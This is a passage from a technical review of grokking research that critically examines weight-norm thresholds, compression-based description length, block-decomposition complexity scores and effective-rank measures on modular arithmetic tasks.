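Liu, Michaud and Tegmark proposed in *Omnigrok* that generalizing solutions lie in a zone of moderate weight norm. A network with large initial weights can fit its training data outside this zone, and weight decay then takes time to bring it into the zone. If weight decay acted alone, the norm would fall from W₀ to W_c in ln(W₀/W_c)/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the norm would halve in about 693 steps.

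*Omnigrok* produced grokking on other kinds of data largely by enlarging the initial weights. This also changes the scale of the network's output. In a ReLU network with k layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α^k. *Two Speeds of Learning* points out that this amounts to the scaling Kumar and colleagues used to control the delay. It also re-examines *Omnigrok*'s example with handwritten digits and concludes that the delay there is an artifact of the unusual training setup, which damages the network's representation early on and so makes test accuracy improve late.

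Truong and colleagues tested the idea of a threshold more directly by recording the norm at the onset while they changed one setting at a time. Except in the last row, p is 59:

| Setting varied | Values | Norm at onset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs used for training | 30%, 35%, 40%, 50%, 65% | 56.4, 55.9, 54.8, 55.1, 55.7 |
| Learning rate, at decay 3 | tenfold range | 48.9, 48.7, 49.1 |
| Test accuracy that defines the onset | 80%, 90%, 95% | 55.0, 54.6, 54.2 |
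| Weight decay | 3, 1, 0.3 | 49, 55, 63 |
| Modulus p | 29, 41, 59, 79, 97 | 42, 48, 55, 61, 67 |

The weight norm at the onset of grokking varies by only 1% to 2% with the share of data used for training. But it rises by more than a quarter when weight decay falls from 3 to 0.3, and it grows with the size of the task.

Such close agreement could reflect a threshold or have other causes. The learning rate changed the grokking time sevenfold without changing the onset norm. That would also happen if the norm and the algorithm both developed at a speed proportional to ηλ, because a higher learning rate would then speed up both equally. The norm is also nearly flat by this stage, falling just 1.5% while test accuracy climbs from 80% to 95%, so any late event would occur at a similar norm. Only runs that grok have an onset norm, so the table can't show whether a network that memorized under the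 same decay and never generalized would settle near 55 too. When Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed at values above and below 55, the network still grokked, so grokking does not require a norm of 55.

The pattern holds only partly for sparse parity, where the label depends on whether a few of the input's bits contain an odd or even number of ones. There the onset norm changed by about 3% over a fourfold range of learning rates, but it varied with the amount of training data.

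Manir and Rupa looked for a threshold shared by different architectures. They measured five networks of width 512, one run each, at the step where test accuracy reached 99%:

| Network | Weight decay | Delay in steps | RMS norm at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, GELU | 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 |
| Fully connected, GELU | 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 |
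| Transformer | 1 | 58,000 | 0.0254 |
| Transformer | 5 | 12,000 | 0.0160 |

The mean is 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032 (14.5% of the mean). Manir and Rupa interpret this as a threshold that depends mainly on width. But the two transformers differ only in weight decay, and the one with stronger decay grokked at a 37% lower norm. This agrees with the shift Truong and colleagues found and is hard to reconcile with a threshold set by width.

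The agreement between architectures also depends on using the RMS norm. The dimensions given imply about 1.15 million weights in each fully connected network and 3.25 million in each transformer. Converted to total norms, the five values range from about 23 to 46, and their spread doubles to about 28%. No theory in this field gives a reason to prefer either norm when networks differ in size.

Manir and Rupa report that ReLU and GELU networks grok at nearly the same weight norm, although ReLU takes 6.9 times as long. They conclude that the activation affects how fast the norm falls but not the norm at which grokking happens. However, the two runs used different weight decays. When both activations were run with a decay of 0.0005, ReLU took 3.3 times as long as GELU and grokked at a 7% lower norm. The delay still differs far more than the norm does, and with only one run of each activation,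 the 7% difference could be chance.

### Grokking while the norm rises

The network that Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay shows that grokking doesn't require a falling norm. *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-World Tasks* (Golechha, 2024), which Truong and colleagues cite, also reports that networks trained on image and text data without weight decay grokked while their norm grew. The norm can also grow during generalization when training penalizes something other than the norm, such as the number of nonzero weights or the rank of the weight matrices.

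The solvable model of Gning and Dohmatob shows how this can happen. One input equals the label (+1 or −1) times a small number ε, and the others are noise. The model multiplies the informative input by the product of two weights, u and v, and gives each noise input its own weight. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, it can first fit nearly all the labels using the noise. By their formulas, the norm is about 3 at that point. To generalize, the model must bring εuv close to 1, so for ε = 0.01, u and v must each grow to nearly 10. By the time test accuracy passes 95%, the norm is about 13.

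In this model the useful signal is weak, so the correct solution needs large weights, while the memorized one needs only small weights. Pressure toward a low norm is therefore harmful, and a weight decay of only 0.001 keeps the model from ever reaching 95%. The model also groks with squared loss and no weight decay, as Gromov's network did on modular addition. This contradicts a remark by Boursier and colleagues that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression tasks without weight decay.

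Many networks fail to grok without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace many of these failures to rounding errors in the softmax. This function computes the probabilities used in cross-entropy by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the right logit leads every other by more than about 17, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. Without decay, growing weights keep raising the logits until most of the learning signal has been rounded away. On this account, weight decay helps by keeping the logits small enough to avoid these errors, and a low norm doesn't help in itself. Their replacement for softmax, StableMax, uses x + 1 in place of eˣ for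 positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones, so its values grow far more slowly.

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) used StableMax in a distillation experiment, which trains a student network partly to match a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113, and the student learned the same operation modulo 107. Trained on 20% of the pairs without a teacher, the student did not generalize within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. With a teacher, it generalized quickly in both cases, and its weight norm rose throughout the runs without decay.

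Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is fundamental to grokking. Their runs show that a network can reach a general solution while its norm grows. They are weaker evidence about how an ordinary network gets there, because the teacher supplies information about the operation that the training labels alone do not, and much of the usual delay disappears. Without a teacher, their networks trained on 30% of the pairs grokked with weight decay but not without it in 15,000 steps, even with StableMax. The first grokking run without decay lasted nearly one million steps, so these networks may only have needed more training. A rising norm is also not evidence of which circuit needs less weight to produce the same logits, since the logits keep growing without decay.

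### The part of the norm that training answers leave free

The total norm mixes weights that hold the training answers in place with weights that have no effect on them. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, separate the two. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of every training logit with respect to every weight. A small change v in the weights leaves all the training logits as they are, to a first approximation, if Jv = 0. If P is the projection onto all such directions, the free part of the norm is

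q = ‖Pw‖.

Musat's two-weight model has one free direction, along which one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount. The model's total norm rises from 1.41 to 2 and then returns to 1.41. Its q stays at 1.41 during memorization and then falls to 0, so q isolates the change from the memorized solution to the general one.

Sager and colleagues measured q in two-hidden-layer networks that learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the pairs. These networks have about 89,000 weights and 17,900 training logits, so at least 80% of the directions in weight space are free. Computing P directly would take a lot of computation, so they estimated q with an iterative solver, without writing out J.

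One experiment compared nine training methods, with three runs of each and the same weight decay setting throughout. At epoch 300, all 27 runs had 100% training accuracy and 0% test accuracy. Five methods, including ordinary backpropagation with Adam, later grokked in every run. The other four never generalized. One of these, feedback alignment, sends errors backward through fixed random weights, and another keeps only the sign of each gradient.

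| Measure | Methods that grok | Methods that only memorize |
|---|---|---|
| q at epoch 300 | at most 22.0 | at least 27.7 |
| Total norm at epoch 300 | at most 42.2 | at least 41.3 |
| q at the end | 5.3 to 8.5 | 26 to 135 |
| Total norm at the end | 13.1 to 26.7 | 35.6 to 150 |

The final values of q are averages for each method. At the end of training, both q and the total norm separate the two groups completely. At epoch 300 only q does, because the ranges of the total norm overlap slightly. In the runs with ordinary backpropagation, most of the fall in q came before the grokking onset. It had dropped from about 30 to 7.6 by epoch 750, before test accuracy reached 95%, and it ended at 5.9.

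Sager and colleagues explain the separation with a short calculation. A true loss gradient has no component in the free directions, so weight decay shrinks the weights there without resistance. A learning signal b that departs from the gradient can keep refilling them. For continuous training without Adam's rescaling,

P(dw/dt) = −λPw − Pb,

and a constant push holds the free part of the norm at ‖Pb‖/λ instead of letting it fall to zero. The memorizing runs serve as negative controls with the same decay setting. But each method either always groks or always memorizes, so a difference in q could reflect the method and have nothing to do with generalization.

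To check this, Sager and colleagues varied one setting within a single method. With ordinary backpropagation and a decay of 0.0001, all five runs grokked, although their average q at epoch 300 was 31.3, higher than in some methods that only memorized. In another series, they added an adjustable push at a right angle to the gradient. One run grokked with a q of 24.9 at epoch 300, while another had a q of 18.6 and failed to meet their criterion for grokking. A network that has learned too little can also have a very low q. At a decay of 0.01, q dropped to 5.7 and the network could not fit its training set. No single early value of q predicts the outcome across these settings, but within each series a lower q goes with more generalization, as long as the network can still fit its training data.

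### When the norm changes but the function does not

Layer normalization, which many transformers use, subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation. Doubling all the values doesn't change the result, so the weights that produce them can grow or shrink together without changing the network's answers. The size of the weights still affects training, because a step of a given length turns a short weight vector further than a long one. Truong and colleagues cite work by Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), who argue that the step size relative to the norm, rather than the norm itself, drives the transition.

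In a one-layer transformer with layer normalization, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at the onset varied by 15% to 17% across training shares, while the norm of the output matrix varied by 3% to 5%. The output matrix comes after the last normalization, so its size directly affects the size of the logits. This makes its norm more informative to plot than the total norm for a network with layer normalization. Manir and Rupa's transformers also use layer normalization, which is another reason to give little weight to the agreement between their total norms and those of the fully connected networks.

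In networks without normalization, the weight norm can also change while the function stays the same. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. For example, a unit with no bias, an incoming weight norm of 4 and an outgoing weight norm of 1 has a total norm of √17 ≈ 4.1. Rescaling both norms to 2 lowers the total to √8 ≈ 2.8, a drop of almost a third, without changing any output. Weight decay favors this balance regardless of what the network has learned, so part of the fall in norm may be unrelated to either the memorized table or the algorithm.

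Within one architecture and one weight decay setting, a norm curve can show when decay starts to outweigh the growth that comes from fitting the data, but not what the network loses as its norm falls. Finding that out requires corrupted labels, to show when the network loses its memorized answers, and a negative control with the same weight decay.

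## Estimating description length by compressing the weights

DeMoss and colleagues argue that the norm of a network's weights is a poor measure of its complexity. Their example is a network whose weights are all 10, which has ten times the norm of one whose weights are all 1, though both take only a few words to describe. They instead measure complexity in bits, by simplifying the weights, compressing them and recording the size of the file.

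### Kolmogorov complexity and two-part codes

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

K(s) = min { length(p) : program p prints s }

A string of a million ones has low complexity, because "print 1 a million times" describes it completely. A program that prints a million coin flips almost always has to contain the flips themselves, so it is about as long as the string. Switching programming languages changes K(s) by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

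No method can compute K(s) for every string s. The length of any program that prints s is an upper bound on K(s). To show that K(s) equals that length, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general procedure can decide which of those programs will ever finish running.

A compressed file gives an upper bound on the complexity of the weights, because the file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs them. The decompressor's length is fixed, so it cancels out when we compare two files from the same compressor. But a shrinking upper bound doesn't prove that the complexity fell. If the file shrinks from 100 kB to 25 kB during training, the final complexity is at most 25 kB plus the decompressor's length, but the initial complexity could have been just as low, because the compressor may work better on the later weights.

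On deterministic hardware, the training code, random seed, training data and step number determine every weight exactly. Together they form a complete description of the network at any step, and this description is about as long after grokking as before it. However, the amount of detail in the weights that affects the network's answers can change, and a useful measure has to isolate that detail.

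The minimum description length principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses the same idea to choose between models. For data D, it prefers the model M that minimizes

C(M) + H(D | M),

where C(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and H(D | M) is the number needed to write down the data for a reader who already has the model. For a network, the second part is its total cross-entropy loss on the training answers, converted to bits. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 leaves one bit to record for that answer, and a network that is certain and correct leaves none.

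For addition modulo 113, the total description length is about 2.2 kB for both uniform guessing and the lookup table, and 9 bytes for the program. If a tenth of the 2,554 training answers were wrong, the shortest description would be the program plus a list of exceptions. Identifying the wrong answers would take about 1,200 bits and giving their values another 1,740, so the total, including the program, would be roughly 380 bytes, about a sixth of the table's length.

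### Why raw weights compress badly

The one-layer transformer's raw weights take up 904 kB, most of which is noise. Each 32-bit number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and 23 for its fraction, and the signs and fractions contain few patterns that a compressor can use. A lossless compressor such as bzip2 has to preserve every bit. If the signs and fractions don't compress at all, the file cannot shrink below 24/32 of its original size, or 678 kB, whatever the network has learned.

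DeMoss and colleagues found that the bzip2-compressed file of a network's raw weights barely changes in size throughout training. On a magnified axis, the file sizes for the regularized networks dip slightly around step 1,000, when the networks generalize. These small changes may only reflect how well bzip2 compresses the weight patterns that each regularizer produces.

The compressed size of the raw weights also fails to track learning on other tasks. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found this with gzip for fully connected networks trained on images of clothing. They also measured the complexity of the weights in five image-recognition networks, one binary digit at a time. Of the 16 digits they kept for each weight, only the top five or so were meaningfully less complex than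 random numbers. Rounding the weights to between four and six bits caused no large drop in accuracy.

Discarding random digits therefore seems safe, but no general test can identify them, because deciding whether a string is random is also uncomputable. A practical method needs another rule for choosing what to discard.

### Discarding detail that the loss does not need

DeMoss and colleagues use the training loss as that rule. They search for the simplest weights that give nearly the same loss, much as JPEG discards image detail that people barely notice. They adapted the idea from a 2014 simulation of two liquids mixing, in which Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette smoothed and rounded each state before compressing it. For a network with weights θ, the procedure has five steps:

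1. **Truncate each matrix.** Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, ordered by their strengths σᵢ. Keep the smallest number of patterns, k, whose strengths add up to at least a share τ of the total. All matrices use the same τ, but k can differ between them.
2. **Round the numbers.** Replace each number w with Δ × round(w/Δ). With Δ = 0.1, for example, 0.23 becomes 0.2 and −0.04 becomes 0.
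3. **Check the loss.** Accept the new weights θ̂ only if |L(θ̂) − L(θ)| < ε on the training data.
4. **Compress.** Run bzip2 on the accepted weights and record the file size.
5. **Search.** Try other values of τ and Δ, and report the smallest accepted file. A Bayesian optimizer uses the earlier results to choose which values to try next.

Truncation saves space only when k is small. An m × n matrix contains mn numbers, while k patterns take about k(m + n) numbers. Keeping ten patterns of a 128 × 512 matrix reduces 65,536 numbers to 6,400. Above k = 102, the patterns would take more space than the matrix, so the procedure stores the full matrix.

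The tolerance ε determines how much detail counts as noise. In principle, the best value minimizes the two-part description length. DeMoss and colleagues set ε to 1 for their plots of total description length. If the loss is an average in natural-log units, as is usual, compression can then raise a network's loss from almost 0 to nearly 1. The description would need up to 1.44 additional bits per training answer, or about 460 bytes in total.

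A tolerance of 1 does not guarantee that the compressed network still gets its training answers right. Suppose that for every pair it gave the right answer a probability of 38% and a wrong one 40%. Its loss would be 0.97, far below the 4.73 of uniform guessing, but its training accuracy would be zero. An experimenter should therefore record the compressed network's accuracy along with its file size.

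The loss check makes an untrained network look simple. A network with small initial weights and one with all its weights set to zero both have a loss close to 4.73. If the two losses differ by less than ε, the procedure can round every weight to zero and produce a tiny file. The file has to grow once the network starts fitting its data, whether it is learning a table or an algorithm, so the early rise in complexity is not specific to memorization.

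The check also uses only training pairs, for which the table and the algorithm give the same answers. Once the algorithm alone can keep the training loss within ε, the procedure can discard the table if truncation and rounding can separate the two. The compressed size could therefore fall while the original network still contains its table.

### The rise and fall during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues applied this procedure to transformers learning four operations modulo 113. One-layer networks learned addition and multiplication from 20% of the pairs, and two-layer networks learned subtraction and division from 30%. The accuracy curves average six random seeds. The experiment compared three training setups:

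| Setup | Generalizes | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | no | rises during memorization and stays high |
| Weight decay of 1 | yes | peaks around memorization, then falls |
| Weight decay, rank penalty and weight noise | yes | peaks, then falls to the lowest level |

The rank penalty adds 0.1 times a matrix's spectral entropy to the loss. Spectral entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank, so the penalty favors matrices that use few directions. The noise is a random number added to each weight whenever the network computes its outputs. Its typical size is 0.01 for addition and multiplication and 0.001 for the other two operations. The network can't rely on weight differences much smaller than the noise, so the compressor can round them away.

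Complexity rose and then fell for all four operations in the regularized networks. The comparison with unregularized networks is cleanest for addition and multiplication, because the unregularized networks collapsed during memorization on subtraction and division. DeMoss and colleagues also varied the tolerance ε and found that looser tolerances gave smaller files, as expected. For fully trained networks, each doubling of ε removed about the same number of bytes.

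### How much of the fall depends on the compressor

The clearest fall came from networks trained to have the properties that the compressor uses. Rounding a weight that ranges from 0 to λ into bins of width Δ takes about

log₂(λ/Δ) bits.

Weight decay reduces the range of the weights, λ, and halving that range saves one bit per weight if the bins stay the same width. Noise lets the procedure use wider bins, and the rank penalty lets it keep fewer patterns. The small files of these networks show that the regularizer works, but they are weak evidence that grokking itself makes a network simpler, because training directly rewarded a smaller range and fewer patterns, both of which shrink the file.

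Networks trained with weight decay alone provide a fairer test. DeMoss and colleagues argue that weight decay does not guarantee a simple network, because small weights can still hold information in their least significant digits. When they repeated the measurement with rounding but no truncation, the files were about twice as large. File size still rose and fell in the networks trained with the full regularizer, but not in the weight-decayed networks trained on addition or subtraction.

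DeMoss and colleagues conclude that only a relatively tight bound can detect the change. Truncation tightens the bound, but it also makes the file size depend on rank. For addition with weight decay, the most common setup in grokking research, the fall in compressed size may be mostly a fall in rank. In that case, the compressed size would add little to a direct measurement of rank. An experimenter could test this by plotting the file size with and without truncation, for a run that groks and for a negative control with the same weight decay.

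### What the file size can guarantee

A short description can guarantee good performance on unseen inputs, if it is short enough. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound from Lotfi and colleagues (2024), which at 95% confidence is

R ≤ R̂ + √( (K + 2 log K + log 20) / 2n ).

Here R is the expected error on new examples, R̂ is the training error, n is the number of training examples and K is the network's complexity. The compressed size can replace K, because overestimating K only loosens the bound.

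For addition, n is 2,554, so 2n is 5,108. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if the numerator is below 5,108. If everything is measured in bits, K, the size of the compressed network, has to be less than about 5,080 bits, or 635 bytes. If the bound uses natural logarithms, each bit counts as only 0.69 and the limit rises to about 920 bytes.

Every network's bound was vacuous, meaning that it permitted any error rate. DeMoss and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the networks have far more parameters than the small dataset requires. Networks trained with the rank penalty and noise had the lowest bounds, but even these guaranteed nothing about the error rate.

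Because the training set is small, the bound gives a useful guarantee only for very short descriptions. Even the 72-bit program `(a+b)%113` would only guarantee an error rate below about 11%, and including the length of its interpreter would raise that figure. The bound correctly gives no guarantee for a network that only stores its answers in a table, however large the training set is. The table takes 6.82 bits per training answer, while the natural-log version of the bound allows at most about 2.9.

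DeMoss and colleagues treat minimizing this bound as equivalent to minimizing the two-part description length. The two are closely related, but the bound grows with the square root of K and the description length grows with K itself, so minimizing them can give different trade-offs between fit and simplicity.

### Comparing the compressed network with the table

DeMoss and colleagues report compressed files 30 to 40 times smaller than those bzip2 produces from the raw weights. For a one-layer network stored as 32-bit numbers, bzip2 should produce a file of 678 to 904 kB, so the final file would be roughly 17 to 30 kB. By this estimate, the compressed network is larger than both the 2.2 kB table it replaces and the 10.9 kB table of all answers, even though it has learned to add.

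DeMoss and colleagues count a model as having compressed its data only if the model and its remaining errors together take fewer bits than the data would under random guessing. By the estimate above, none of the one-layer networks meets this standard. Their compressed size falls during grokking but remains larger than the table.

With a larger modulus, the network would be more likely to compress to a smaller file than the table of answers. At p = 1,000, a table of 20% of the answers would take up about 249 kB. The same one-layer architecture would have about 453,000 weights, because only its input and output embeddings grow with p. If it compressed equally well per weight, its file would be roughly 34 to 60 kB. Checking whether a network that generalizes has a smaller file than the table would test the compression account more directly than checking only whether its description length falls.

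Another approach, prequential coding, avoids writing down the weights. A sender and a receiver train identical networks on the answers sent so far. Each new answer takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, where *p* is the probability the current network assigns to it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) compares this code with one in which both sides have the final network from the start, and proves that the prequential code's extra length is an upper bound on a form of the parameters' description length, up to a correction term.

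For modular addition, the prequential code could be much shorter than the compressed weights. If the sender and receiver trained their networks until they grokked each time, and 20% of the pairs were enough for that, the first 20% would take about 2.2 kB to send and the rest would add little. But they would have to train the network many times. The code's length also measures how efficiently a network learns from a growing dataset, so it cannot be used to find when complexity falls within a single run on fixed data.

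### Scoring small blocks of weights

Other estimates of Kolmogorov complexity are based on how often simple programs produce a pattern. Researchers have run vast numbers of small Turing machines, which are minimal models of a computer, and recorded how often they produced each pattern. The coding theorem method (CTM) estimates the complexity of a pattern with frequency m as −log₂ m. The resulting lookup tables cover grids of zeros and ones no larger than 4 × 4.

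The block decomposition method (BDM) extends these tables to large matrices. It cuts a matrix into small blocks and adds up

CTM(b) + log₂ n_b

over all distinct blocks b, where n_b is the number of times b occurs. A block that occurs 1,000 times adds only about ten bits more than one that occurs once.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied BDM to grokking in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*. They trained a 48-layer transformer on half of the pairs for four operations modulo 97. Before scoring the weights, they replaced each one with 0, 1, 2 or 3 according to its quartile within its layer. Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor doesn't change their quartiles, so weight decay cannot lower the score through shrinkage alone. Each symbol also makes up a quarter of the layer at every training step, so any fall in the score must come from how the weights are arranged.

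The score stayed high from step 100 to step 1,000, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as the network generalized, and was lowest at step 100,000. A two-layer network showed the same pattern. When Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels, the score remained high, so fitting the training data was not enough to lower it. This is a useful negative control, although a network that memorizes correct labels and fails to grok would be a better one.

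In a further control, shuffling the weights of a trained network returned the score almost to its initial level. This result was nearly inevitable, because quartile rounding preserves only the arrangement of the weights, which shuffling destroys. The score also depends on the order of the hidden units, which does not affect what the network computes. Swapping units changes the 4 × 4 blocks but not the singular values of the matrices. Effective rank, spectral entropy and two other matrix measures fell at the same time as BDM, which makes the fall more credible but leaves it unclear what BDM adds.

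It is also unclear how the method scored blocks with four symbols, or the 8 × 8 blocks in one robustness check, because the tables cover only binary blocks up to 4 × 4. Zhang and colleagues report a "causal link" between simplification and function, but their evidence is a correlation across layers, in which the layers whose scores fell most also contributed most to the answers (R² ≈ 0.88). This correlation is also hard to reconcile with two of their other results. The middle layers simplified most in a 12-layer network, but skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 of the 48-layer network hardly affected accuracy.

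Bakhtiarifard and colleagues point out that BDM also becomes less sensitive to structure in large matrices, where it mostly counts repeated blocks. Only 65,536 binary 4 × 4 blocks are possible, and a random matrix of about 3.1 million entries already contains 95% of them. The researchers applied BDM to networks trained on clothing images, with each weight reduced to one bit, and it tracked learning no better than gzip did.

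Their alternative, the quantized block decomposition method (QuBD), rounds each weight to a fixed number of bits, typically eight. It collects the top bit of each weight into one binary matrix, the next bit into another, and so on, then scores each matrix from the lookup tables and adds the scores. Dividing the total by the score of a random array of the same size gives a value near 1 for unstructured weights. The sum can overestimate complexity because it counts information more than once when several matrices share it.

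Bakhtiarifard and colleagues measured QuBD in a grokking run on arithmetic modulo 97. The network fitted its training data within the first few epochs, and its validation loss reached zero after about 1,000. Complexity stayed high while the validation loss was high, then fell once it reached zero and kept falling. In a clothing-image network that began to overfit, complexity rose. The order of events in the grokking run suggests that simplification followed generalization, but one run cannot establish a general rule.

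BDM and QuBD start high because they score random initial weights as complex, whereas the procedure of DeMoss and colleagues can start low because it discards whatever has no effect on the loss. The two kinds of measure may also show complexity falling at different times, since QuBD counts any trace of the table left in the weights, while the loss-based procedure can discard the table as soon as the algorithm suffices. Experimenters who want to use the timing of the fall as evidence should therefore run both on the same checkpoints.

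### Same features, different compressibility

Networks that use the same features can still compress differently. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Grokking vs. Learning* by training networks with one hidden layer on 70% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. When they multiplied the initial weights by a factor w₀ above about 0.4, the networks grokked. Below that, test accuracy followed training accuracy closely, a pattern they call steady learning. In both cases, most hidden units specialized in a single frequency. The average inverse participation ratio was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning, close to the 0.5 of a pure wave.

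To measure compressibility, Manning-Coe and colleagues removed the smallest weights in each layer and plotted test accuracy against the share removed. If A is the area under this curve, the compressibility is

c = 1/(1 − A).

If a network stayed perfectly accurate until it had lost 80% of its weights and then failed completely, it would have A = 0.8 and c = 5. This measure counts the weights a network can lose, not the bits needed to describe the remaining weights.

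Among the steadily trained networks, a smaller w₀ made the network more compressible but raised its final training loss, and the trade-off was roughly linear. Among the grokked networks, w₀ made no significant difference. Compressibility did not correlate with test loss, so it did not predict which networks generalized better. The linear trade-off disappeared when Manning-Coe and colleagues increased the batch size from 64 to 200.

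With ten times as much weight decay, one steadily trained setup could lose 95% of its weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. It was 25 times as compressible as the original model and at least five times as compressible as the grokked networks in the main experiments. But its average inverse participation ratio had fallen almost tenfold, so its features had changed. The smaller differences at the original weight decay are therefore better evidence that the same features can have encodings of different lengths.

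A difference in compressed size between two networks therefore doesn't show that one relies more on a lookup table. Comparing checkpoints within a single run avoids differences in training settings, but the direction of change still depends on the compressor. In the grokking runs of Manning-Coe and colleagues, compressibility under pruning peaked just after test accuracy rose, at 67% above its final level. It then declined while the units continued to concentrate on single frequencies, so the networks, judged by pruning alone, became more complex as their Fourier features became cleaner.

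## Counting the directions and linear maps a network uses

When DeMoss and colleagues trained networks on addition with weight decay alone, file size fell only if the compression procedure could drop weak patterns from the weight matrices. An experimenter can count those patterns without a compressor and, as with the weight norm, without knowing the algorithm. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that rank falls both in a transformer that groks modular addition and in a 12-layer network that groks handwritten digits.

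### Singular values and effective rank

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. All the inputs of length 1 form a sphere, which the matrix stretches and rotates into an ellipsoid. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . Each singular value is the factor by which the matrix scales inputs along a particular direction, so a value of zero removes them. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so their rank usually stays at its maximum whatever the network learns.

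Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, a 2007 paper on signal processing, replaced this whole-number count with a continuous one. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them and take the exponential of the entropy:

p_i = σ_i / Σσ_j,  effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

If a matrix has four equal singular values, each share is 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.6. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the true rank. Scaling the whole matrix up or down doesn't change it. Weight decay can still lower the effective rank over time, because it removes the random initial weights, which spread over all directions, while gradient steps keep renewing the learned weights.

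The two examples also show that a fall in effective rank isn't enough to tell whether a network has dropped some directions or amplified others. Growing one of the first example's four singular values from 1 to 7 gives the second example. The effective rank falls from 4 to 2.6, although the matrix passes on the other three directions as strongly as before. It would fall by the same amount if the first value stayed at 1 and the other three shrank to 1/7.

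Mehendale and Chopra observed such amplification in a fully connected network that learned addition modulo 97. The network had 128 hidden units and squared activations, and was trained with squared loss. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the effective rank of its first weight matrix fell from 114 to 104. The largest singular value nearly doubled over this period, while the weakest 63 directions kept roughly their original size.

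The size of this fall depended on ε, a small constant that AdamW adds to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Late in training, the gradients were so small that ε dominated the denominator, and AdamW acted like gradient descent with a learning rate of about 100,000. Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with different values of ε. The effective rank ended at 118 with an ε of 10⁻⁶, 105 with the usual 10⁻⁸, and 95 with 10⁻⁹. Test accuracy was 100% in every case. In this network, stronger weight decay made the fall smaller, from 15% with no decay to 0.5% with a decay of 0.1, because it held back the growth of the leading directions.

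Published values can also differ because papers use different formulas. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) squares the singular values before computing the shares, which gives strong directions more influence and lowers the second example's effective rank from 2.6 to 1.3.

### Counting the directions a network can lose

A more direct test is to delete directions and see what changes. Mehendale and Chopra truncate one matrix to its k strongest directions and leave the rest of the network as it is. They then find the smallest k that meets one of two criteria:

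- **Accuracy count:** the truncated network keeps 99% of its test accuracy.
- **Output count:** the outputs change by at most 10%, so that ‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1‖f‖, where f contains the original outputs for all test inputs and f_k the outputs after truncation.

For networks trained with cross-entropy, they first subtract each input's average logit, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities.

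The accuracy count can fall even if the network gets no simpler. Suppose the output for the right answer is 0.30 and the highest wrong output is 0.27. Deleting a weak direction lowers the first by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, so the prediction flips and the direction counts as necessary. Later in training, the two outputs are 0.60 and 0.13. The same deletion changes them to 0.58 and 0.15, and the prediction stays correct. Because the margin has grown, the direction no longer counts as necessary, even though it contributes as much as before.

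This happened in the fully connected network. Around the grokking onset, at step 12,500, the accuracy count was about 110 of 128. By step 20,000 it was 65, which suggests that the network had stopped using almost half of its directions. But the median margin had more than quadrupled in the meantime, and the output count was the same as before the onset:

| Step | Median margin | Accuracy count | Output count | Effective rank |
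|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 0.025 | 119 | 122 | 116 |
| 20,000 | 0.470 | 65 | 122 | 114 |
| 100,000 | 0.611 | 89 | 127 | 104 |

After step 20,000, the accuracy count rose while the effective rank fell. The squared activation explains why. If a hidden unit receives h_top from the strong directions and h_rest from the weak ones, deleting the weak ones changes its value by

(h_top + h_rest)² − h_top² = 2h_top·h_rest + h_rest².

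The first term grows with the strong directions, even if the weak ones stay the same. As the strong directions grew, deleting the weak ones did more damage, and the margin did not grow enough to compensate. The 65 strongest directions alone gave 99% test accuracy at step 20,000 but only 58% at step 100,000. The same growth made the matrix look simpler by effective rank but more complex by accuracy count.

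### Why the transformer ends with fewer directions

Mehendale and Chopra trained a one-layer transformer on the same task with cross-entropy loss, and its output count did fall. They measured the embedding, the output embedding and the two feed-forward matrices. Before the transition, each matrix needed 27 to 53 directions to keep the outputs within 10%. At the end of training, 8 to 13 were enough, a narrowing they call subspace crystallization. The final accuracy counts were almost the same as these output counts, so growing margins cannot explain the fall.

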